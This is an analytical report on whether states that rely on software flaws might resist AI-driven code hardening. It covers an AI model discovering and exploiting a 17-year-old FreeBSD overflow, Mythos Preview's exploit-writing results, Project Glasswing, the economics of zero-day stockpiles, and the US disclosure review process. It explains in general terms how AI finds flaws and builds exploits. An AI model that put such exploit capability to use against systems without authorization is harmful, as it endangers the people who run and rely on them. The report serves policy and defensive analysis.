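# State Hacking Interests and Government Policy on Widely Available AI Code Hardening

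## What AI code hardening is and why a state might oppose it

AI code hardening means using artificial intelligence to make software harder to break into. An AI system can find flaws in a program and fix them, rewrite the program in a safer language, or prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. In 2026, AI companies began doing some of this work on hundreds of widely used programs.

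Governments have reasons both to oppose and to support repairing software flaws. Their intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use these flaws to get into computers and phones, so a repair may close off a way in. But repairs also make their hospitals, power grids and ministries safer, because these run on much of the same software.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend. One vulnerability, publicly documented in unusual detail, remained for 17 years in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on many servers.

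In November 2008 FreeBSD's developers added code to help a file server check who is sending it requests. The code copied part of each incoming message into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit, though that part could be as long as 400 bytes. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which held the address of the next instructions to run, so a sender who chose the excess carefully could control what the machine did. This is called a buffer overflow, and it is one of the most familiar mistakes in programming.

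The flaw came to light in March 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a vulnerability, with little further instruction. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the overflow and wrote an exploit for it. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. This one gave an outsider with no account complete control of the server.

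At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Nicholas Carlini reported it to FreeBSD on March 19 and suggested a fix. He sounded a little nervous in the report, which Anthropic later published in *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, writing that an error this plain "feels like something that would have been caught". FreeBSD replied the same day. In *rpcsec_gss*, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) corrected the code with a small patch that checks that the copy will fit.

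FreeBSD (2026) announced the patch on March 26 and told users to upgrade. Only servers with one optional component loaded were vulnerable to the attack on the system's core. The advisory is inconsistent about whether an attacker had to log in first. Its impact section refers to an authenticated user, but its problem description, the patch note and Carlini's report all describe an attack that works before login.

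A patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The paper also cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. A flaw therefore loses its value to state and criminal intruders gradually, as organisations install the patch.

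### Three kinds of hardening

The FreeBSD repair is an example of finding and fixing flaws one at a time. This method can remove any type of flaw, including logic bugs, where the code runs without crashing but does something its design forbids, such as letting someone log in without a password. Older tools look for crashes, which logic bugs rarely cause. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. However, the method leaves in place any flaw that has not been both found and fixed.

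That second category is large. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, or about 12%. In May the figure was 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. The comparison is rough because the May count covers only Mythos Preview, while the November count covers every Claude model. Anthropic also lowered some of its November totals after finding duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard*. Still, repair is clearly the slow part. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail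 of Bits, describes a similar effort using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and also concludes that finding the bugs is now the easy part.

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language can prevent a whole class of flaws. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, let a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which Rust and Java normally prevent. In ordinary Rust, the overlong FreeBSD message would at worst have stopped the program. A rewrite does not fix logic bugs, because a faithful translation reproduces the faulty rule.

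Fewer results have been published on AI rewriting than on AI bug-finding, and those available are single cases that give no success rate. In October 2026 Anthropic presented an AI-generated interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, but it was new code, not a conversion of an old program. Memory-safe languages also do not prevent every memory flaw. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers on a shared computer apart, even though the monitor was written in such a language. The flaw was in code that bypasses the language's checks to access memory directly. The model could not turn it into a working exploit.

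The most thorough kind of hardening is machine-checked proof, also called formal verification. Someone writes down exactly what a program must never do, and a person or an AI constructs a mathematical proof that no permitted input can make it do that. A small separate program checks every step of the proof. Language models' tendency to make things up therefore matters little, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

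Until recently such proofs took experts years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components used to build larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as an answer to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, and turned them into statements about every input up to a set size. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs.

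The proofs guarantee only limited security for these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Within those bounds, they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but they rule out a logic bug only if the statement to prove mentions it. RISC-V is also much less common than x86, the chip design in most servers and PCs. Work on x86 has begun. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering an entire x86 program of a standard Linux type.

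For an agency that depends on breaking into systems, the differences between these methods matter more than the headline numbers. A patch removes one flaw, while a rewrite or a proof can remove flaws the agency has not yet discovered, though the agency can still exploit logic bugs, stolen passwords and careless employees.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. The researchers believed they had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Human experts reviewed 198 reports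 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely.

Most of these figures came from Anthropic, which sells the model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. The dashboard has since partly answered this by showing that reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined. But Anthropic prioritises the more severe findings, and most candidates have had no outside review. For attack skill, there is independent evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant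 improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, mostly large technology companies, as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IAPS calls the arrangement differential access, which means giving defenders a powerful tool earlier, or with fewer limits, than everyone else.

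Both outside critiques concern who was left out. IAPS noted that the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, seemed to be missing. Schneier and Lie objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems to defend first. No government agency is among the launch partners either, and access to the strongest models became an open dispute with governments later in 2026.

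Glasswing is a small example of differential development, the strategy of deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of the harmful ones they guard against. AI code hardening suits this strategy because defenders who get a capable model first can fix flaws before attackers with a similar model find them.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Anthropic held the model back because its usefulness to defenders could not be separated from its usefulness to attackers. To find a flaw, a model has to work out how some input could make a program behave in a way its developers never planned for. To confirm the flaw, it usually has to build that input, which is the beginning of an exploit. Defenders also have good reason to try writing the full exploit. In the FreeBSD case, the source code suggested that standard protections would block an attack, and only the attempt to write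 an exploit showed that none of them applied.

However, a model can become good at finding flaws before it becomes good at exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group, treats these as separate capabilities and notes that an attacker needs both. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment, though the test left out some of the browser's outer defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by a model that could both turn flaws into partial exploits and assemble those into complete attacks. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvement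 in coding and reasoning, so a government that wants the defensive skill to spread has to expect some of the offensive skill to spread with it.

### What different parts of a state stand to lose

Agencies within a state have different interests in hacking. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the American NSA and the British GCHQ, collect foreign communications, often by breaking into the equipment that carries them. They want lasting access that the target does not notice, and a patch can end years of collection. Both agencies also have a duty to protect their own country's systems. Military cyber units want to be able to disrupt an enemy's networks on command, so they have to prepare a way in long before they need it and hope it still works when they do.

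Police forces care mostly about phones. They use lawful hacking, the authorised use of existing vulnerabilities, to reach data they cannot otherwise read, and many buy the tools from private firms. They have a direct stake in what models like Mythos Preview find. In April, the exploits that Carlini and colleagues were holding until the flaws were repaired included one that bypasses a smartphone's lock screen. Civilian cyber defence agencies, such as CISA in the United States, have nearly the opposite interest. They want patches sooner because they answer for break-ins at hospitals and water companies.

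The hacking agencies may not lose overall. IAPS suggests that individual zero-days may become less valuable as more people discover the same flaws, but that a state with enough computing power could find new ones on demand in whatever software a target uses. An agency confident of doing that has less reason to defend its old stockpile, though it might still want to stop everyone else from searching as well as it does.

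### The hypothesis, and the means a state would need

The hypothesis is that states that rely on software flaws for spying, military operations or policing will act to slow, steer or ration AI code hardening, at least partly to keep those flaws usable. For this to be true, the agencies that use the flaws must expect a real loss from hardening and win the argument against colleagues who want the flaws fixed. The government must then do something that leaves software weaker, or hardened later, than it would otherwise be.

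Motive is the hardest part to establish. A government that restricts a model like Mythos Preview may fear only criminals and foreign spies, but the restriction would look the same from outside if the government wanted to protect its own hacking. One useful test is whether the measure would make sense for a government with no hackers of its own.

A state has little power to resist AI code hardening through its equities review, the procedure by which a government decides whether to tell the maker about a vulnerability or keep it secret for use. The review covers only flaws that the state itself holds, so it gives officials no veto over what others find and fix. Suppose an American agency had known about the FreeBSD overflow in 2025 and its review had ended in a decision to keep it secret. Anthropic's model would still have found the flaw, and FreeBSD would still have patched it in March.

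A state that opposes code hardening would have to resist it by other means. It can require anyone who discovers a flaw to report it to the authorities, who may then use it before a patch arrives. IAPS describes such a pipeline in China. A state can also control exports of the tools, decide who may use the most capable models, or secretly weaken a product or a security standard. Or it can mandate lawful access, which legally requires companies to be able to give the authorities the content of communications or devices.

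These levers work better against some kinds of hardening than others. A duty to report flaws can affect bug-finding, where each flaw is a separate item that someone can report. It does little against a rewrite in Rust, which removes flaws that nobody ever listed. Limits on access to the best models could slow all three kinds. A secret weakness can survive a rewrite, and even a proof, if it sits in the rules that the proof assumes are correct. With lawful access, the opening is there by design, and the company has a legal duty to keep it working.

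## What a secret vulnerability is worth and how AI changes it

An intelligence agency that finds a vulnerability can keep it and use it, or tell the software's maker, who will normally fix it for everyone. Keeping it is safe for the agency's own country only as long as nobody else knows about it. If a hostile government or a criminal gang finds it too, they can break into hospitals and banks at home that the agency could have protected.

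So the agency needs to know how likely it is that someone else will independently find a vulnerability it holds in secret, which is called rediscovery, and how long the vulnerability will stay useful. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure these things. Both describe a period before AI models could search code well, so they serve as a baseline for judging what AI changes.

### How long secret flaws last

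*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examines 207 exploits from a private group that finds flaws and writes code to use them. Outsiders almost never see such records. Some of the group's staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for a state's stockpile. The data leave out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

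The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. The researchers checked whether anyone else had since made each flaw public, and more than half were still publicly unknown. They then used survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating lifetimes when many patients are still alive. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the full 14 years it was 40%. No feature of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted how long it lasted, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

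*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug reports instead. It counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, usually before a patch came out. The data covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four products. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

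These figures are corrected from an original version that gave rates of 15% to 20%. The Hill reported the earlier rates in July 2017 in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Days later Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the bugs counted as duplicates in Chrome were ones that the same person, or Google's own testing software, had reported twice. Herr and colleagues had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this from the revision because no public research shows how the government's flaws differ from everyone else's.

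The two studies disagree mostly because they looked at different flaws. People who report bugs to Google or Mozilla find many that standard testing tools can detect, while exploit developers look for flaws worth keeping and often search by hand. More valuable flaws seem harder to rediscover. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug-finders, told Herr and colleagues that the most severe flaws in its programmes drew duplicate reports 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next tier down. The *Taking Stock* method also misses some rediscoveries, since few people report a flaw that already has a patch.

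The gap is smaller than it first appears. RAND estimated the 6.9-year average with a model in which the risk of exposure stays constant. Under that model, about 13.5% of exploits would be exposed each year, which is close to the rates for Chrome and Firefox. The 5.76% figure is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, and the lifetime estimate uses only the 127 exploits with good dates, so the two need not match. The evidence supports only a rough range of 5% to 20% a year.

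Neither study measured how often adversaries find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what an agency most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND counted flaws becoming public, while critics of secrecy worry about these undisclosed discoveries. The NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017 provide a little direct evidence. Someone else had already discovered and used one of five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warned against concluding much from that 20%, because nobody outside the NSA knows how large its full collection was.

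### When keeping a flaw pays

A simple model shows how these rates affect the decision. Let V be the value of the flaw to the agency over a year, *a* the chance that a hostile party finds it in that year, and L the loss if one does. The agency should keep the flaw secret if V is greater than *a* times L.

Suppose L is $100 million. All the inputs are illustrative. The lowest rate in the table is RAND's, the middle one is close to the Android figure, and 60% is a guess at the rate if many hostile groups search for vulnerabilities with capable AI.

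| Yearly chance of hostile discovery | Keep the flaw if its yearly value exceeds | Same, if disclosure itself does $10 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $5.7 million | Any value at all |
| 20% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $50 million |

The last column shows the harm, D, that disclosure can cause if attackers learn from the patch before everyone has installed it. Counting D, the agency should keep the flaw when V is greater than *a* times L, minus D. With a low rediscovery rate, this rule can justify keeping even a flaw the agency has no use for. But the rule overstates the case for secrecy, because someone will probably patch the flaw one day and much of the same harm will follow then, so keeping it mostly postpones D.

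The model also assumes that the agency counts the whole loss. In practice the agency gets V, while L falls mainly on companies and the public. At the 20% rate, keeping a flaw benefits the country only if it is worth more than $20 million a year, but an agency that counts only a tenth of the loss would keep one worth just over $2 million.

AI affects this calculation in two ways, depending on who uses it. If hostile groups get better search tools, *a* rises and keeping flaws becomes less attractive. If a software maker or an AI company finds and repairs the flaw, the agency loses its access, but the country also stops being exposed. Repairs therefore shorten the time over which the agency gets V and the public bears the risk, without changing which is larger. If defenders had a 60% chance of finding and fixing any given flaw each year, it would last about 1.1 years on average instead of 6.9.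 The agency might still be right to keep the flaw, but it would be worth much less.

### What a rival state does

An agency also has to think about rivals who face the same choice. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this as a game between two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw either stockpiles or discloses it, without knowing whether its rival found it first.

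Disclosure leads to an immediate repair and gives both states a payoff of 0. A state that is alone in stockpiling the flaw gains 1, and its rival loses 1. If both stockpile it, their advantages cancel out. In either case, each state also loses δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that represents the damage criminals and others do with the unrepaired flaw.

The model has no stable outcome in which both states disclose, except in the extreme case where δ equals 1, because a state that expects its rival to disclose everything can safely keep whatever it finds. If the rival also finds the flaw, it will get the flaw fixed, and if not, the first state is the only one with the weapon. When the states are equally skilled, both stockpile as long as δ is no more than one third. Above that, one discloses while the other stockpiles. If their skills are very unequal, the weaker state is more likely to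 be the one that discloses.

In that basic version, the chance of rediscovery depends on the states' skill. Moore and colleagues then treated it as a separate number, *r*. For two equally skilled states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile as long as

δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r).

At a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, both sides would stockpile until δ reached 0.89, so they would tolerate almost any damage to the public. At 20% the limit is 0.67, and at 60% it is 0.25. A higher rediscovery rate makes a secret less valuable because the rival is more likely to have it too. If AI makes both sides much better at finding vulnerabilities, the game predicts that at least one of them will disclose more.

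The game in Moore and colleagues' paper has no party like Project Glasswing, which repairs flaws without asking either state. If such a party is equally likely to find the flaw whatever the states do, adding it shrinks every gain and loss by the same proportion, so the states' best choices stay the same. Outside repair would therefore make stockpiles less valuable without giving either government a new reason to disclose. The game also leaves out slow patching, failed attacks and third countries, so it is better at showing the direction of these effects than their size.

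### Nobody but us

Agencies have long answered the problem of rediscovery by arguing that there are some flaws only they can exploit. The NSA calls such a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when it judges that no one else can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to use. He argued that the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get such a weakness fixed. In the model, *a* is close to zero in this case.

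The advantage behind a NOBUS ("nobody but us") claim can come from computers, but also from rare mathematical skill, physical access to the cables that carry the world's communications, legal power over American technology companies, or a bigger budget. Critics have long doubted some of these claims. A flaw bought from a dealer is hardly exclusive, because the dealer may sell it again. NOBUS also requires an agency to keep its own tools secret, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue, an exploit leaked by the Shadow Brokers.

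Cheap AI discovery most weakens claims of secrecy that rest on the skill needed to find a flaw. After Mythos Preview found flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, an agency can no longer assume that a flaw will stay secret because a rare expert would need months to find it. A flaw's age is also a poor guide to whether the next scan will find it.

Access to cables and legal power over companies do not depend on finding flaws, so AI search leaves them largely intact. An agency with a stronger model or far more computing power than its rivals might even gain a new kind of NOBUS advantage. That advantage would last only until rivals had something similar, and the agency would have to keep guessing when that was.

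### The price of an exploit

Exploit prices are another measure of what secret flaws are worth, though most sales are private. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects public figures from before Mythos. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android, and $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp and iMessage. In 2012 an iPhone flaw could sell for about $250,000. People in the trade attribute the rise to better security, which makes a working exploit harder to build.

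These buyers want a reliable method that does not alert the target and that nobody else has. Breaking into a modern phone usually takes several flaws used in sequence, called an exploit chain. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI can make bug reports very cheap without making chains very cheap. In their model, the cost of each exploitable flaw includes a share of the cost of checking every candidate, and few candidates turn out to be useful. In an invented example, a scan produces 1,000 candidates for $20,000, or $20 each, and checking each one costs $500. If 45 are both real and exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs about $11,600, before anyone has built a chain. AI can now do much of the checking too, so the gap between the cost of a candidate and the cost of an exploitable flaw should narrow. But buyers also pay for secrecy, which a cheaper search does not provide.

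Software makers pay for flaws too, but far less. Google paid just over $17 million in rewards for bug reports in 2025, its highest total so far and over 40% more than in 2024. At Crowdfense's prices, that year's total would buy about three iPhone exploits.

*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, another RAND study, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated what it would cost the Marines to have at least five working cyber weapons at all times. Using prices from the broker Zerodium, it put the cost at $125 million to $375 million over five years. The estimate rose to about $625 million when the study assumed that the weapons were complex and that flaws would last only from one minor software update to the next. These are rough planning figures, but they suggest that a military whose exploits expire faster could buy more.

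### What happens to existing stocks

The simplest prediction is that AI hardening makes existing stockpiles of vulnerabilities less valuable. If a flaw is equally useful each year and its expected life falls from 6.9 years to 1.1, it loses about 84% of its value. The effect is larger for operations that need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft products. If each of four flaws independently has a 5.7% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that all four stay secret for the year is 79%. It falls to 41% if the yearly risk for each flaw is 20%, and to under 3% if the risk is 60%.

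Agencies have more to lose in routers and servers than in phones. Tierney and colleagues estimated from zero-days that attackers had used that flaws in business network equipment and servers lasted 1,115 days on average, against 132 for phones, though the samples were small, at 10 and 20 flaws. Phone exploits already have short lives, but agencies may have counted on years of undetected access to routers and servers. Flaws that survive heavy AI scanning become scarcer, however, and their price may rise. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many of the flaws found by Mythos Preview governments already had.

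A more worrying prediction is that holders will use their exploits before patches make them useless. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a 2026 forum post by someone who disclaims a substantial background in cybersecurity, raised this possibility after the announcement of Mythos and Glasswing. Every use of an exploit risks revealing it, so an agency normally saves its best ones for important targets. An agency that expects a patch anyway has less reason to wait, so the months when defenders are scanning hardest could be unusually dangerous.

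The strength of this incentive depends on what the agency is waiting for. If a flaw has a 5.7% chance of exposure over the next year, waiting makes sense when next year's target is worth at least 6% more than today's. If the chance is 60%, next year's target has to be worth at least two and a half times as much. The forum post includes a similar objection to its own argument, that a truly important target may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that waiting still makes sense. A spy agency hoping to reach a foreign leader's phone would probably wait, while a criminal group has less reason to.

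Moore and colleagues also analysed a version of their game in which the first state to attack wins. The state that is quicker to strike then always attacks, however skilled its rival is. But when rediscovery rates are higher, the more hesitant state discloses the flaw in more cases, because it fears being hit first. An agency that expects to lose such a race may therefore prefer to have the flaw fixed.

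If attackers rushed to use old exploits, detected zero-day attacks should rise. Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, the last full year before Mythos, and 48% of them were in business technology. But a higher count for 2026 would not prove that attackers were using up stockpiled exploits, because they could also have used AI to find new flaws. A sudden run of attacks on old flaws shortly before their patches came out would be better evidence.

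The remaining possibility, raised by IAPS, is that a state with enough computing power could find new zero-days on demand. Even without AI, exploit development was fairly quick. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to finishing an exploit was 22 days, and 71% of exploits took no more than a month. A state with a model like Mythos Preview could shorten both the search and the development, and would then need a smaller stock of zero-days. Finding replacements on demand is less reliable for a military unit that must get into a specific network on a specific day, since 10% of the exploits took over 90 days to build.

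Well-equipped states seem less likely to rush to attack than to replace their exploits faster as their existing stockpiles lose value. Smaller states and police forces that buy a few exploits from dealers are in a weaker position, because they would suffer the same kind of losses but lack the means to find replacements. Even the strongest agencies can replace what they lose only if enough flaws remain to be found.

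### Do flaws run out?

Ablon and Bogart saw two possible explanations for the low rediscovery rate in their data. Flaws might be very hard to find, or there might be so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. Fixing one flaw does little for security if there are very many, because an attacker can find another, but if there are few, each fix takes a real opportunity away from attackers.

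The overlap between independent searches gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose two scans of a program each find 100 flaws. If 50 of them are the same, the program has about 200 flaws that such scans can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only 5 are the same, it has about 2,000. The estimate tends to be too low, because both scans will find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Rediscovery rates therefore matter beyond the decision about any single flaw, since high overlap would suggest that defenders could eventually fix most of the flaws their tools can find.

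Repeated AI scans of Firefox are the closest thing to a test of whether one scan can find all of a program's vulnerabilities. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla later attributed 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview, including 180 of high severity. The later search found about 13 times as many high-severity flaws in a browser that experts and automated tools had been examining for years, so the earlier scan had clearly come nowhere near finding them all.

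This still does not show that the supply of flaws is endless. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, and Mozilla ran it inside a large automated testing system, so the comparison mixes better tools with more effort. A proper test would run the same model with the same effort after each round of repairs. If it found fewer flaws each time, the supply that model can find would be shrinking. A stronger model might then find flaws that the first could not.

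If developers add flaws at a steady rate, the number in a program at any time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. Shortening that lifetime from 6.9 years to 1.1 would reduce the total from about seven years' worth of new flaws to about one. By this estimate, AI hardening could eliminate most of the old reserve, but there would always be some recent flaws to find. Safer languages and proofs of correctness would reduce the number of new flaws, while careless use of AI to write software could increase it. Old devices whose makers no longer issue updates will keep their flaws for as long as people use them.

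The flaws that remain in well-scanned code may also be harder to rediscover. Herr and colleagues describe a simulation by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT, in which the rediscovery rate was 9% for immature software and under 1% for hardened software. An agency that found a flaw in hardened code might therefore be able to keep it secret for a long time.

On the best reading of this evidence, flaws are plentiful now and could become scarce in the most closely watched software, though not everywhere. An agency's discoveries would then depend on how its tools compare with the maker's. If the maker scans every release with an equally good model before shipping it, the agency would have little left to find.

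### Hacking without secret flaws

All of this matters less because states often do not need zero-days. Ablon and Bogart wrote that many offensive operations, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public. Such flaws work against anyone who has not installed the patch. An intruder can also steal a password, trick an employee, or break in through a supplier.

Figures on break-ins support this, although they cover criminals as well as states. Pesoli and colleagues cite two industry reports from 2025. Verizon reported that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and by abusing login details in 22%. The security firm Mandiant reported that, in the cases it investigated where it could identify the way in, exploits were the most common (33%), followed by stolen login details (16%) and phishing emails (14%). The exploit shares include known, unpatched flaws, so zero-days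 account for only part of them.

In the keep-or-disclose model, V should therefore include only what a secret flaw adds over the next best way in. A secret flaw adds close to nothing against a company that leaves its servers unpatched for months, but it may be almost the whole value of an operation against a foreign ministry that patches promptly and trains its staff, or against a locked phone whose owner will not give up the passcode. AI code hardening thus threatens a fairly small part of state hacking, the part aimed at the best-defended targets. The agencies that pursue those targets have the strongest motive to resist hardening.

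## How governments decide whether to disclose a vulnerability

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, such as the NSA's interest in spying or the Treasury's in protecting banks. The process formally began in 2010, but agencies did not follow it for the first few years. Zetter reported in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found internally without bringing them to the National Security Council.

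US officials kept the process secret until 2014, when they revealed it while denying a news report that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. In November 2017 the government published a new charter for the process (United States Government, 2017). Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the charter as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools.

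### One flaw through the American review

If an NSA analyst had found the FreeBSD overflow in 2025, a year before Anthropic's model did, the flaw would have qualified for review, because the charter covers any flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA would have sent a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret to the review's secretariat, which the NSA also runs.

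The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to claim a stake and agree or object. If the NSA wanted to keep the flaw and the Department of Homeland Security objected, the two would have seven business days to try to settle the matter.

An unresolved case goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets monthly. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and seven departments: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can contest the result through the National Security Council. A disputed case could take about seven weeks to reach a vote, whereas FreeBSD patched the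 real flaw one week after Anthropic reported it.

If the board chose disclosure, the NSA would normally tell FreeBSD within seven business days and then check that a fix followed. If the board chose secrecy, it would reconsider every year until someone disclosed or patched the flaw. Evidence that criminals or a foreign state were exploiting the flaw would trigger a faster review, in which the board would have one business day to decide. The board can also take a middle course by warning only certain organisations, restricting how agencies use the flaw, or letting the maker find out indirectly.

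The charter lists many questions for the board to consider but gives no formula for combining the answers. Members ask how widely the product is used, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch. They weigh these answers against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or criminal investigations, and ask whether another method would work as well. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

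The FreeBSD flaw affected only servers with one optional component loaded, which would have helped the case for secrecy. It gave an intruder complete control, which would have strengthened the arguments for both secrecy and disclosure.

These judgements are difficult even for people who know the product well. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many flaws. The company may know its direct customers, but not how many medical devices or bank machines contain its code.

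### Flaws that skip the review

The largest known gap is that flaws an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from review. Flaws that a foreign government shared under an agreement restricting their use are also exempt. According to Zetter, agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

This exemption covers some of the flaws that most need review. Zetter explains that sellers need a non-disclosure agreement when they may sell the same flaw to other customers. The government then has good reason to think that others know about the flaw, but its contract prevents the board from considering disclosure.

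An agency can also buy access without learning what the flaw is. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review.

The gap could widen if the government buys more of its hacking tools. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asks whether the United States has the suppliers and purchasing system needed for more offensive operations. If the military met that need by buying more from dealers on restrictive terms, its stockpile would grow without giving the board more vulnerabilities to review.

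### What the published figures leave out

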